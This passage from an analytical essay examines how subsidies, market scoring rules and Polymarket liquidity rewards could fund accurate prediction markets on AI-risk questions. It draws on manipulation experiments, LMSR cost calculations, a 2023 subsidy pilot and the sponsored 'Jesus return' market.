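| Technology | $0.26 billion | 1.1% |
| Weather | $0.16 billion | 0.7% |

The technology category, which probably includes most contracts about AI, had about $260 million in trading volume across 4,308 markets, an average of about $60,000 each. Most of these markets probably had much less, because trading is concentrated in a few events. Across all subjects, the busiest 1 percent of Polymarket events drew 64 percent of the volume, according to *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026).

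Serious questions can still attract many traders when they are in the news. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, the blogger Scott Alexander noted in early 2026 that several thousand people had put $6 million into a market on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would soon lose power. The same exchange had a $686,000 market on how often Elon Musk would tweet that week. A contract on an AI bill days before a vote might attract as much money as either. Alexander's list of important questions that the exchanges don't cover includes whether AI will be misaligned, which can't be settled in a week.

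### Manipulators who pay by accident

Some people trade to move the price. Some politicians, for example, have bet on themselves to look like winners. Traders who push the price away from the true probability can expect to lose money to whoever pushes it back. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson calls such manipulators "in essence noise traders" and welcomes them.

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adds a manipulator to Kyle's model. The manipulator wants the price near a target that the other traders don't know. Suppose traders expect an oil company to push the price of a climate contract down by 5 cents on average. They allow for the 5 cents, so the average push has no effect, but they can't predict how far the push on a given day will differ from the average. That unpredictable part hides informed traders' orders as ordinary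 noise does, so being informed becomes more profitable. More people then find research worthwhile, and the price can become more accurate on average.

Hanson concedes that an individual manipulator who buys raises the price if other traders can't tell why the person is buying. He argues that, before any such trade, the chance of meeting manipulators draws in people hoping to profit from them. He cites two laboratory studies in support, but *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) presents laboratory evidence against the view that these markets withstand manipulation.

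The best evidence on what happens after someone pushes a price comes from Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*. They ran their experiment on Manifold, where people bet with a play currency that could at the time be converted into charitable donations at 100 units to the dollar. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets, many of them about AI, to three groups. In one group they bought Yes until the price rose 5 percentage points, in another they bought No until it fell 5 points, and they left the third alone.

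Prices in the first two groups therefore started about 10 points apart. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, so other traders had undone less than half of the push by then.

In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, one reason a push to the price can last is that it persuades traders who are unsure of the probability and learn partly from the price. Markets with more traders reversed 33 percent of the push in a week, compared with 17 percent for the others. Where the forecasting site Metaculus had an estimate for the same question, 47 percent was reversed in a week, compared with 23 percent elsewhere, though this difference was only marginally significant.

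Another reason is that traders had little to gain from correcting the price. Rasooly and Rozzi skipped any market that would have cost them more than $2 in donations to move. When the price was near 50 cents, a trader who reversed a push that cheap could expect to gain about 10 cents. After Manifold introduced markets in a currency that people could exchange for dollars, they moved 110 of them by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72 each, and prices again returned only part of the way.

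The experiment doesn't refute Hanson and Oprea, because the pushes were small and unexpected, so traders had no reason to prepare for them. But it does show that a manipulator who spends $2 adds little money for informed traders to win. In a thin market on AI risk, a company that wanted its models to look safe could perhaps lower the displayed probability for a few dollars and expect it to stay lower for weeks.

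Someone who can change the outcome collects money from the other traders. Bitcoin Magazine's *Traders Took $8.2 Million From Polymarket's Five-Minute Bitcoin Bets, Study Found* describes research by David Dai, Ruizhe Jia and Shihao Yu on contracts that depended on the price of Bitcoin five minutes later. A small group moved the price of Bitcoin and won their bets at ordinary bettors' expense. An AI developer's staff would have a similar advantage on any contract that depends on what the company decides to admit. Ordinary bettors who suspect this have one more reason to stay away.

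### Why noise traders are missing

Noise traders can be absent because rules keep them out, because they lost money and left, or because they never started trading, and each cause needs a different remedy.

Rules clearly kept people out of American election markets. After Kalshi opened its markets, daily purchases rose from $0.3 million on the first day to $114 million on election day. Some people get around the rules, though. Polymarket's offshore exchange is officially closed to Americans, but Crane estimates that they accounted for about 30 percent of its volume in the year to April 2026. US law also allows the regulator to prohibit contracts on terrorism, assassination and war, which could rule out some questions about AI catastrophes. Lifting such a ban would not make the questions popular, however. Britain has long allowed betting on almost anything, yet when Whitaker and Mazlish wrote,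 the betting exchange Betfair rarely offered markets on economics or science.

There is less evidence that noise traders lose and leave. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that buyers of contracts priced below 10 cents lost about 19 cents per dollar, though that estimate is uncertain because a few big events drive it. The 10 percent of accounts that had most favored these long shots made 27 percent of the next month's purchases of them. Traders at every level of experience lost money on long shots. Many people who lose money this way evidently keep trading. Some others probably quit, but the large number of new accounts would hide their departure. Almost half of the two million accounts in the Bloomberg analysis had won or lost less than $10, which could mean that people tried betting once and lost interest. AI traders could speed up these departures by taking beginners' money faster.

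For most questions about AI risk, the most likely explanation is that noise traders never came. Even in the week of a presidential election, the average House race on Kalshi attracted less than $10,000. If bettors there lost money at the same rate as in Kalshi's election markets as a whole, they lost about $90 per race, to be shared among everyone who had researched it. By the same rough arithmetic, an average technology market on Polymarket would provide around $550 over its lifetime. That might pay someone to read a new law, but not to test a model for dangerous capabilities. A sponsor who wants that kind of work would have to cover almost the whole cost.

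## How a market scoring rule lets a sponsor pay for information

Robin Hanson designed the market scoring rule for sponsors who want a forecast but don't know which researcher to hire and can't tell careful work from guesswork. The sponsor sets aside a sum, anyone can change the forecast, and the money goes to the people whose changes brought it closer to the truth. If nobody improves the forecast, the sponsor pays nothing. The essay *Prediction Markets “Fail” To Mooch* calls this arrangement an "information prize" and argues that a market offering one needs no gamblers.

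### Paying one forecaster

A scoring rule is a formula that pays a forecaster according to the probability they gave to what then happened. The logarithmic rule, which dates from 1952, pays

*a* + *b* ln(*r*)

where *r* is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, ln is the natural logarithm, and *a* and *b* are dollar amounts that the sponsor chooses. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so *a* works as a flat fee and *b* sets how much the forecaster loses for having put a low probability on what happened.

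Suppose a sponsor sets both at $1,000 and asks a researcher whether the AI law from the earlier examples will take effect. If the researcher believes the probability is 60 percent, reporting 60 percent brings an average payment of $327, compared with $307 for reporting 50 percent and $222 for reporting 80 percent. Whatever the researcher believes, reporting that belief brings the highest average payment, and statisticians call a rule with this property proper. The rule also rewards research. If the researcher believed 50 percent before studying the bill, the study raised the average payment by $20.

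Scoring rules work well for one person but badly for a group. A sponsor who asks ten researchers for a probability has to pay for all ten answers and then combine them. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, points out that no formula for combining them behaves sensibly in every respect. For example, if every researcher thinks two events are unrelated, the combined forecast should treat them as unrelated too. It also shouldn't matter whether the researchers hear a piece of news before or after the sponsor combines their numbers. The only formulas that satisfy both conditions pick one researcher and ignore the rest.

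### A chain of forecasters

Hanson's solution is to have everyone share one forecast. Anyone may replace the current forecast with their own and collect the scoring-rule payment for it, provided they agree to cover the payment owed to the person before them. The flat fee cancels out, and a trader who changes the probability from *p*(old) to *p*(new) ends up with

*b* ln(*p*(new) / *p*(old))

where both probabilities are those of the outcome that occurs. With the logarithmic scoring rule, the result is the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR.

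Suppose *b* is $1,000 and the sponsor opens the forecast at 50 percent. A trader who moves it to 60 percent gains $182 if the law takes effect (1,000 × ln(0.6/0.5)) and loses $223 if it doesn't (1,000 × ln(0.4/0.5)). If the true probability is 60 percent, the trader earns $20 on average, the same amount that the lone researcher earned by improving on 50 percent.

Two more traders then change the forecast.

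| | Change in forecast | Payment if the law takes effect | Payment if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trader | 50% to 60% | +$182 | −$223 |
| Second trader | 60% to 80% | +$288 | −$693 |
| Third trader | 80% to 70% | −$134 | +$405 |
| All three together | 50% to 70% | +$336 | −$511 |

The bottom row shows what one trader would have received for moving the forecast straight from 50 to 70 percent. Each trader pays off the one before, so the sponsor pays only for the difference between the opening forecast and the last one. More trades would cost the sponsor nothing extra if the forecast still ended at 70 percent. If the law fails, the sponsor collects $511, because the traders moved the forecast away from the actual outcome.

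This also limits the sponsor's loss. The sponsor loses the most when the final forecast puts 100 percent on the outcome that occurs. If the forecast opened at 50 percent, that loss is 1,000 × ln 2, or $693. If *n* possible outcomes start with equal probabilities, the limit is *b* ln *n*, so a question with ten possible answers would cost at most $2,303. If the opening probabilities are unequal, the limit is *b* ln(1/*p*), where *p* is the lowest of them. The limit holds no matter how many people trade or how much they know. Hanson advises sponsors to open the forecast at their own estimate, which lowers the expected cost because they don't pay traders to tell them what they already believe.

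### The same rule with shares

Most people would rather buy shares than report probabilities, and the LMSR can run as an automatic market maker that sells them. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, derive the cost function from the scoring rule:

*C*(*q*) = *b* ln(*e*^(*q*₁/*b*) + *e*^(*q*₂/*b*) + … )

Here *q*₁ is the number of shares that traders hold in the first outcome, *q*₂ the number in the second, and so on. A trader who buys shares pays the increase in *C*. The price of the next tiny fraction of a share in outcome *i* is

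*pᵢ* = *e*^(*qᵢ*/*b*) / (*e*^(*q*₁/*b*) + *e*^(*q*₂/*b*) + … )

The prices always add up to $1, and each one rises as people buy that outcome.

When *b* is $1,000, a trader has to buy 405 Yes shares to move the price from 50 to 60 cents. The price rises during the purchase, so the shares cost 55 cents each on average, or $223 in total. If the law takes effect, the shares pay $405 and the trader makes $182. Otherwise the trader loses the $223. This profit and loss match the scoring-rule payments.

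The number *b* is called the liquidity parameter because it also sets how much money it takes to move the price. When *b* is $1,000, buying 40 shares for about $20 moves the price from 50 to 51 cents. When *b* is $10,000, the same move takes 400 shares and about $200. The sponsor's subsidy pays for both depth and accuracy, so a sponsor who chooses a small *b* to save money gets a price that anyone with a few hundred dollars can easily move.

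A single LMSR can also cover combinations of events. Suppose a sponsor wants to know whether the AI law will take effect and whether an AI system will cause a serious accident. Two separate markets would put at most $693 each at risk, or $1,386 in total. One market on the four possible combinations has the same maximum loss, and its traders can also bet on the chance of an accident if the law takes effect. These conditional bets help a sponsor who is deciding whether to support the law. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, proves that such a bet leaves the probability of the law itself unchanged, and that with three or more outcomes only the logarithmic rule has this property. Computation becomes an obstacle as questions are added, since 30 yes-or-no questions have more than a billion combinations.

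### Why informed traders now trade

The no-trade theorem assumes that whatever one trader wins, another must lose. The sponsor's money makes that assumption false. Chen and Pennock note that when the market maker expects to lose money, traders as a group expect to win.

Traders A and B from the earlier example start at 50 percent, and each receives news about the bill that is right 70 percent of the time. In an ordinary market, B saw A's offer to buy and declined to trade, so the price stayed at 50. If the market instead uses an LMSR with a *b* of $1,000, A can act on good news by moving the price to 70, expecting to earn $82. B infers A's news from the move. If B's news is also good, B moves the price to 84 percent, and if it is bad, B moves it back to 50. Averaged over both cases, B expects to earn $69 for adding information A didn't have, and the price ends up reflecting both traders'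 news.

Neither trader needed someone to take the other side. Under a market scoring rule, one informed person is enough to improve the forecast, which isn't possible in an order book, however much that person knows.

The theory assumes that traders are risk-neutral. A cautious trader moves the price only part of the way to what they believe. A trader without much cash would do the same, because everyone has to deposit the most they could lose. Hanson mentions paying in lottery tickets instead of dollars as a theoretical fix. A group of cautious traders who agree can also move the price further than any one of them would alone.

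### What a rare event costs

The average payment for a correct change has a simple form. If the price was *r* and the true probability is *p*, it is

*b* × [ *p* ln(*p*/*r*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*)) ]

The part in brackets is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how much information it takes to get from one probability to another. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) uses this identity throughout. A sponsor who runs an LMSR therefore buys information at a fixed price of *b* per unit.

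An important correction can contain very little information in this sense. Suppose a market puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 percent, and a researcher finds good reason to think it is 4 percent. With a *b* of $1,000, the researcher who moves the price to 4 percent gains $693 if the catastrophe happens and loses $21 if it doesn't, for an expected gain of about $8. The sponsor could lose up to $3,912, because a market that opens at 2 percent could end at 100 percent.

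The last column of this table gives the loss the sponsor must be able to bear for the average payment to cover a piece of research that costs $5,000.

| Correct change | Average payment, *b* = $1,000 | Sponsor's maximum loss, *b* = $1,000 | Maximum loss if the average payment is $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | $20.14 | $693 | $172,000 |
| 10% to 15% | $12.24 | $2,303 | $941,000 |
| 2% to 4% | $7.93 | $3,912 | $2.5 million |
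| 0.1% to 0.2% | $0.39 | $6,908 | $89 million |

For the 2 percent market, *b* has to be about $630,000. For small probabilities, the payment for correctly doubling the estimate is roughly 0.39 × *b* × the old probability, so with *b* fixed, a tenfold drop in the risk cuts the payment about tenfold.

If a coin comes up heads, that is some evidence for a forecaster who said 60 percent over one who said 50. If no catastrophe happens, that is almost no evidence for a forecaster who said 2 percent over one who said 4, because both expected no catastrophe. Any payment that depends only on the outcome therefore has to reward the better forecaster mostly through a large sum in the rare case where the catastrophe occurs. The payments also don't depend on how much the sponsor values the information. Learning that a catastrophe is twice as likely as people thought may be worth far more than learning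 that a coin is biased, but the sponsor can pay more for it only by raising *b*.

The sponsor must have the $2.5 million available but will probably not spend it. If trading closes with the price at 4 percent and the true probability is also 4 percent, the sponsor's average cost is the $5,000. It collects $13,000 from the researcher 96 times in 100 and pays out $437,000 the other 4 times. A sponsor might also find it odd that its largest payment would come due just after a catastrophe.

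The researcher faces the same gamble from the other side, and it is unattractive. To earn an average of $5,000 for the work, they must stake $13,000 and expect to lose it 96 percent of the time. Economists often model caution by assuming that people value the logarithm of their wealth. Under that assumption, a researcher with $100,000 in total wealth would stop trading when the price reached about 2.3 percent, so the price would reflect almost none of what they had learned.

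Other scoring rules change these figures. The quadratic rule, the other common choice, does worse on rare events. By my arithmetic it would need a maximum loss of about $12 million to pay $5,000 for the same correction. Chen and Pennock describe a market maker that

 behaves like the cautious researcher, valuing the logarithm of its own wealth. If the sponsor builds its 2 percent estimate into that maker, $5,000 for the correction requires a maximum loss of only about $790,000. But the saving has a price. If no catastrophe happens and traders have pushed the forecast down to 0.1 percent by the close, this maker pays out about $46,000, and the LMSR pays about $12,000. Chen and Pennock prove that for a given maximum loss, no market maker of this general type can be deeper than another at every price. A sponsor can choose where to put the depth, and for AI catastrophes it belongs near zero.

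### Bluffing and waiting

Under the LMSR, someone who trades only once does best by trading honestly. A trader who can trade again may do better by misleading the others and then profiting from their mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that whether this works depends on how the traders' information is related.

The traders may all have imperfect readings of the same fact. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the question is whether a factory used poor materials, and each customer knows whether their own unit of the product broke. The readings are independent of one another given the answer, so the only equilibrium (a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing) has every trader report honestly at the first opportunity. Traders A and B are in this position, and A gains by going first because the first trader expects $82 and the second $69.

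The other possibility is that each trader holds a different piece of the information. Suppose Alice and Bob each flip a coin that the other can't see, and a contract pays $1 if both are heads. The contract could represent a disaster that happens only if two separate safeguards fail, where each trader has inspected one. The price opens at 25 percent and *b* is $1,000. If both trade honestly, the first to trade earns $216 on average and the second earns $347, because the second can combine both pieces of information. Both would therefore prefer to trade last.

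Suppose Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again, and Alice's coin is tails, so the contract is worthless. If she honestly pushes the price to zero, she earns $288. She could instead pretend to have heads by pushing the price up to 50, which loses her $405. If Bob has tails, he corrects the price and she doesn't recover the money. If Bob has heads, he thinks both coins may be heads and raises the price, and she then makes a large profit by pushing it down to zero. Chen and colleagues work out an equilibrium for a version in which Alice's only choices on her first turn are to be honest or to pretend to have heads. With fair coins, she bluffs one time in three when she has tails. Bob knows this, so when he has heads he raises the price only to 75. Her correction then earns $1,386. Since Bob has heads half of the time, the bluff earns her $288 on average after the $405 loss, the same as she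 earns by being honest.

With more traders, the usual response is to wait before revealing information. In *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, Gao, Zhang and Chen study puzzle-piece markets with a fixed order and number of turns. They show that a trader reveals nothing until everyone whose last turn comes earlier has finished. The price can therefore stay uninformative until just before the market closes, which is little help to a sponsor who wants early warning. They also cite a laboratory study by Jian and Sami, where participants behaved much as the theory predicts when everyone knew the trading order in advance.

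Chen and colleagues propose paying less for later trades. This discount makes bluffing less profitable, because the trader takes the loss at full value and the later gain at a reduced one. They prove that the price then converges to the fully informed price at an exponential rate. The discount also reduces the reward for research that somebody finishes late, which would be a real drawback in a market that runs for years.

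Much of the information about AI risk is probably split among people like puzzle pieces. One person knows what a model did in a test, another knows how well the company guards it, and a third knows what a regulator plans to do. People who read the same published evaluations and reach different conclusions are more like the customers with broken products. Most real questions involve both kinds of information, and Gao and colleagues found no general answer for such mixtures.

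### When trading cannot combine what people know

Delay would matter less if the price always ended up reflecting the traders' pooled information. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) identifies the contracts for which it does.

His example of failure works like a contract that pays if two coins match. Alice sees one coin and Bob sees the other. Whatever they see, each thinks the chance of a match is 50 percent. The price opens at 50 and neither has any reason to move it, although together they know the answer for certain. A larger subsidy doesn't help, because it can't reward traders for correcting a price that looks right to them.

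Ostrovsky calls a contract separable if, whatever the traders' shared starting beliefs, there is some chance that at least one trader has information that moves their own estimate away from the price as long as the contract's value is still in doubt. He proves that the price of a separable contract converges, as the close of trading approaches, to the estimate the traders would make if they pooled everything they knew. This holds in every equilibrium, even with only a few strategic traders, both for market scoring rules and for markets with noise traders like Kyle's. For any contract that isn't separable, there are starting beliefs under which the market can get stuck at a price that differs from the pooled estimate.

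The contract on two heads is separable, so bluffing can delay the right price but not prevent it. A contract is also separable if it pays in exactly one of the possible combinations of facts, or if its value is the sum of the traders' pieces of information. A contract on whether exactly one of two AI companies will sign a safety agreement is not separable. If each company's staff know only their own plans, and outsiders think each company has a 50 percent chance of signing, the price could stay at 50 percent. The sponsor can avoid this by listing a separate contract for each company.

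Ostrovsky's result describes where prices end up but doesn't guarantee how soon they get there. In his main model, trading rounds come at ever shorter intervals before the close, with no limit on their number. He also assumes that traders share a prior, are risk-neutral, and can work out what the others' trades imply. The last assumption is demanding, and *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) uses separable contracts to test whether AI traders can meet it.

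Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) note in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* that small changes in what traders know can make a separable contract non-separable, or the reverse. They let traders buy more information in every round and find that as this information becomes cheaper, nearly all contracts end up with the right price. Cheap research therefore helps with a market scoring rule, whereas in Grossman and Stiglitz's unsubsidized market it could leave everyone with the same beliefs and no reason to trade.

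### Choosing the depth, and what happens when news breaks

The sponsor has to set *b* before knowing how many people will trade. If it is too small, the price swings with every trade, and if it is too large, a few traders with modest sums can't move a wrong price very far. The ordinary LMSR keeps the same depth however much people trade. Abraham Othman and co-authors proposed a version in which *b* grows in proportion to the number of shares that traders hold. The market starts shallow, with little of the sponsor's money at risk, and deepens as it becomes popular. In return, the prices of Yes and No add up to more than $1, and the difference works like a fee. If *b* is 5 percent of all shares, a Yes and a No share bought at even prices cost about $1.07 together. The fee can cover the sponsor's losses on a popular question, but if only a few specialists care about the question, the market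 stays shallow and the fee discourages them from trading.

A different design, the dynamic parimutuel market, also needs very little subsidy. Traders who backed the right outcome share everything staked, and the price of a share rises as more people buy it. *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets*, by Chen, Reeves and colleagues, finds that traders who expect somebody better informed to come after them hold back some of what they know or stay out altogether. Because the sponsor contributes little, most of the winnings again have to come from other traders.

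In *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026), traders can submit evidence along with a forecast. The market's depth, *b*, shrinks as good evidence accumulates, while the sponsor's loss stays limited. The main example is a market on which of two language models is better at some task, with test questions as the evidence. The sponsor learns why traders believe what they do, which an ordinary price doesn't reveal. Somebody has to judge the evidence, though, and the paper proposes using a language model, whose judgments traders could stake money to challenge.

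The main practical objection to all fixed rules is that they lose heavily when news breaks. A human market maker who hears that the president is about to sign a bill withdraws their offers, but an LMSR keeps selling at the old price until somebody moves it. Suppose the market on the AI law opened at 20 percent with a *b* of $1,000, and an analyst spent weeks on the bill and correctly moved the price to 30 percent, earning $28 on average. Then the president signs, and the first person to see the headline moves the price from 30 to 99 percent and makes about $1,194 in a few seconds. The sponsor's total loss is still within its limit of $1,609, but most of the money went to someone for reading the news slightly before everyone else.

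On average, more than 95 percent of the sponsor's payments in this market go to whoever trades first on the outcome. The rare-event market has the same problem on a larger scale. If the true risk is 4 percent and trading stays open until everyone knows the answer, the sponsor's average cost is $111,000. The researcher gets $5,000 of that, and the other $106,000 pays for news the sponsor would have received free.

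A sponsor can avoid most of this waste by closing the market before the answer comes out, since it then pays only for the last forecast made before the close. That is easy when the date is known, as with a vote or a scheduled report. *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* (2014) offers a way to keep the market open by changing the cost function so that traders earn nothing for information about to become public but the full reward for everything else. Accidents and leaks have no scheduled date, and a sponsor who tries to pause trading when one happens has to detect it before the fastest trading program does.

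Even a sponsor who pays only for research has to guess how much to offer. Prediction markets once gave a high probability that inspectors would find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. *Prediction Markets "Fail" To Mooch* argues that people with direct knowledge existed, but that the market offered them far too little to share it. A comment below the essay adds that such a market appears to work properly, and that it may be hard to tell how large a subsidy it needed. The same could happen with a contract on whether an AI company is hiding a dangerous test result. A subsidy of a few hundred dollars would attract people who follow the news, and their trades would produce a plausible price, but an employee who had seen the result would have no reason to risk a job for that amount.

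## Liquidity rewards and what subsidy trials have shown

Most of the traders are on Kalshi and Polymarket, which run on order books, so a sponsor can't simply install a market scoring rule there. A sponsor can instead fund liquidity rewards, which pay traders to keep buy and sell offers posted close to the current price.

### How Polymarket scores an offer

Each rewarded market has a daily pool of money, a minimum order size and a maximum distance from the midpoint, *v*. Under the formula in Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards*, an order posted *s* cents from the midpoint scores

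size × ((*v* − *s*) / *v*)²

with an extra multiplier for games in progress. If *v* is 3 cents, an order for 100 shares scores 44 points when it is one cent from the midpoint, 11 points at two cents and nothing at three. Doubling the size of an order doubles its score, but halving its distance from two cents to one quadruples it.

Polymarket adds up a maker's points separately for buying and for selling Yes, and counts only the lower total. A maker who posts on only one side still gets a third of that side's points, unless the midpoint is below 10 cents or above 90, when they get nothing.

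Polymarket checks the order book once a minute, at a random moment, and works out each maker's share of the points. At the end of the day it averages each maker's share over those 1,440 checks and divides the reward pool in proportion. A maker who holds a tenth of the points all day in a market with a $100 pool earns $10, and one who holds a tenth for only half the day earns about $5.

The formula can reward quotes on rare events even when the bid and ask imply very different probabilities. If the midpoint of a contract on an AI catastrophe is 2 cents and *v* is 3, a maker who bids 1 cent and asks 3 earns 44 percent of the top score, though the ask is three times the bid.

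Since February 2026, anyone has been able to add money to the reward pool of a Polymarket market. In an example from TradeInformer's *What are Sponsor Rewards on Polymarket and how do they work?*, a sponsor funds ten days of rewards by depositing $1,000 with a limit of $100 a day, and gets nothing back.

Polymarket itself spends heavily on liquidity rewards, but not on questions like those about AI risk. It set aside more than $5 million for April 2026, all of it for sports and esports, including $10,000 for every English Premier League match. In August it added $1 million for cryptocurrency contracts that last between five minutes and four hours.

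### Paying for offers instead of information

A scoring rule pays traders for improving the forecast, while liquidity rewards pay them for posting offers near the current price, whether or not that price is accurate. A market maker who knows nothing about AI can collect these rewards. Someone who spends weeks researching a question and then buys from that maker gets nothing directly from the sponsor, but can buy more shares while the price is still wrong.

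The sponsor's money can therefore reach the researcher through the maker's losses. In Bartlett and O'Hara's break-even condition, a reward of *r* per contract adds to what the maker earns from the spread and from uninformed customers, and helps to cover the losses to informed ones:

*s* + *r* + (1 − α)σ ≥ αℓ

If every customer is informed and the maker loses 48 cents on each contract, a pool of $100 a day covers the losses on about 200 contracts, ignoring the spread.

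If no informed trader turns up, the makers keep the rewards and the sponsor has paid only for an orderly order book. With a scoring rule, the sponsor would have kept most of that money. But rewards have two advantages. Makers can withdraw their offers when news breaks, so the sponsor doesn't pay a large sum to whoever reads it first. Rewards also attract other people's capital, while the depth of a scoring-rule market depends entirely on how much the sponsor is willing to lose.

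### A 2023 pilot with an automated market maker

Before sponsored rewards existed, one person with a small grant tried subsidizing serious questions on Polymarket directly. Americans could not legally trade there, so the organizer recruited a partner who was not a US citizen. They put $6,040 into six markets through a program that posted offers to buy and sell around the clock, much as a scoring-rule market maker does.

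| Market | Money supplied | Recorded gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine cuts Russia's land link to Crimea by November 1 | $2,960 | −$2,942 |
| The claimed room-temperature superconductor is real | $1,210 | −$938 |
| North Korean nuclear test | $805 | −$454 |
| Military intervention in Niger | $455 | −$28 |
| Ceasefire in Ukraine by the end of the year | $305 | −$41 |
| GPT-4 has at least 500 billion parameters | $305 | +$11 |
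| Total | $6,040 | −$4,391 |

The organizer credited the program with $76,292 of trading and calculated that each dollar had produced $17.37 of volume. That figure divides the volume by the money lost. Dividing by the money supplied gives $12.63.

The table overstates the paper losses as of the date of the report. For four markets, the organizer recorded the full cost of the shares the program still held, without subtracting their resale value. But those shares were bets on events that never happened, so they became worthless unless the program sold them in time.

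Two thirds of the loss came from the contract on Crimea. An automated market maker buys Yes shares from anyone who wants to sell them, so as the chance of a Ukrainian breakthrough shrank, the program spent nearly all its money on shares that were losing value. The sellers may have studied the war closely or just read the news faster than the program adjusted.

The organizer concluded that unattended automated market makers are useful for keeping a forecast running while a story develops quickly, but lose huge amounts of money when the price moves far. The organizer called them "definitely suboptimal" for a sponsor who wants research on a question that changes slowly, and recommended hiring a full-time trader instead. The trader would offer to trade large amounts at regular intervals and stay out of the market at volatile moments, which would also keep most of the subsidy away from people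 who only react to headlines.

The pilot did not test accuracy. The organizer published screenshots showing tighter spreads and more offers after the program started, but had no unsubsidized markets for comparison. The money influenced which questions Polymarket listed. Three of the six markets, with more than $214,000 in combined volume, existed because the organizer asked for them. Polymarket turned down other requests because it preferred short questions that might go viral, and a market the organizer wanted on AI regulation never opened. The organizer thought a bigger subsidy would have had more influence.

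### $70,000 behind the return of Jesus

The largest test of sponsored rewards on a single question so far came on February 17, 2026, when a Polymarket user called SixCart put about $70,000 behind the market "Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?". The payment, which *Polymarket Traders Vote on Jesus' Return* (Capozzalo and Squiffs, 2026) describes as accidental, offered makers $35,634 a day for two days.

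Makers responded within minutes. *How Sponsored Liquidity Rewards Rewired Polymarket's Jesus Market*, by the prediction-market data vendor Telonex, compares the order book in the week before with the three days after. The amount on offer at the best prices rose 23.5-fold, and the total over the 25 best price levels rose 15-fold. Pushing the price up by a cent became 7.8 times as expensive, and pushing it down by a cent 12.7 times. The spread stayed at a tenth of a cent, the smallest the exchange allows.

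| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Makers active in a day | 302 | 639 |
| Share of volume going to the five biggest makers | 56.5% | 36.9% |
| Large trades after which the best offers refilled within 30 seconds | 27.3% | 49.9% |
| Share of the time that someone could buy $100,000 of Yes shares | 4.3% | 100% |

Trading volume is harder to establish. Capozzalo and Squiffs report more than $29 million in 24 hours, which can't be right. That same week, InGame put the total since the market opened at about $22 million, and in mid-March Fortune (2026) put it at $45 million, less than the two earlier figures combined. The $29 million was more likely the total to date. Telonex counted only $11.5 million from late November to February 20. Double counting may explain part of the difference, since Polymarket's raw records list both sides of every trade.

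The price hardly moved after the rewards arrived. Yes was at about 4 cents in the week of the sponsorship and again in late April. It had climbed to that level from under 2 cents earlier in February, before the rewards. Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* attributes that rise to a second market on whether the first one's price would go above 5 cents. People who had bet on Yes in the second market could profit by pushing up the first. But the price peaked at 4.7 cents on February 10, and the second market settled at zero after more than $665,000 of trading.

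Few Polymarket traders can have believed there was a 4 percent chance that Jesus Christ would return by the end of the year. Parry (2026), in *Why is "Will Jesus Christ return" a Polymarket bet?*, explains that a buyer of No has to leave the money in the market until then, while US Treasury bills pay about 4 percent a year with much less risk. A No share bought at 96 cents in mid-February earned an annual return of just under 5 percent, so hardly anyone had a reason to push Yes lower. Exchanges can reduce this distortion by paying interest on long positions.

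The rewards may even have supported the price. A comment on the LessWrong post *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year* attributes the contract's persistently high price partly to Polymarket's liquidity rewards. Because the price is below 10 cents, a maker has to keep bidding for Yes to earn rewards. The same would be true of a contract on an AI catastrophe, where the difference between 1 and 4 percent matters far more.

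SixCart's $70,000 produced so much depth partly because nobody had inside information about the Second Coming, so market makers could safely post large offers. The same amount would probably produce much less depth on a contract about whether a company is hiding a dangerous test result.

The money could instead have funded a scoring rule. An LMSR with a maximum loss of $70,000 that opened at 4 percent would have cost its sponsor less than $900 if the event didn't happen, however far traders pushed the price down. But anyone could have moved its price from 4 to 5 cents for about $230, whereas the order book could absorb a $100,000 purchase after the rewards.

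It is unclear how much of the $70,000 Polymarket paid out. Some users complained that their rewards were far smaller than the advertised pool implied, and a Polymarket developer said the company had since added a way to cancel a sponsorship. Some liquidity remained after the two days ended. Orrery's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?*, a page that tracks the market, showed $1.8 million of liquidity in late April. By June a similar page, Accrue's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?*, showed $881,000 and only $53,000 of trading in a day. The two trackers may measure liquidity differently, and the market was already popular, so these figures can't show how much of the effect lasted.

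### Whether deeper markets are more accurate

In theory, market depth improves accuracy because informed traders can earn more from what they know. The evidence is mixed, and hardly any of it comes from markets with subsidized liquidity.

In an early study, *Is Liquidity Related to Prediction Market Efficiency?*, Tetlock (2007) found no benefit from liquidity. He recorded prices and offers on TradeSports about every 30 minutes from March 2003 to October 2006, for contracts on sports events and stock indexes that settled within a day. Bettors on the exchange overpaid for unlikely outcomes and underpaid for likely ones. This bias was no smaller in contracts with narrow spreads, deep order books or heavy trading, and in five of six comparisons it was larger.

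Tetlock also tested whether liquidity helped prices absorb news. Makers tend to withdraw before news arrives, which could make thin markets look quicker than they are. To get around this, he used TradeSports' late-2004 changes to its fees and price increments, which affected how easy it was to trade but not the games or the stock market. More liquidity made prices slower to respond. A typical drop in the spread, from 4 points to 2, was enough to keep a contract priced at 55 that would eventually pay 100 from reaching 60 in the next half hour.

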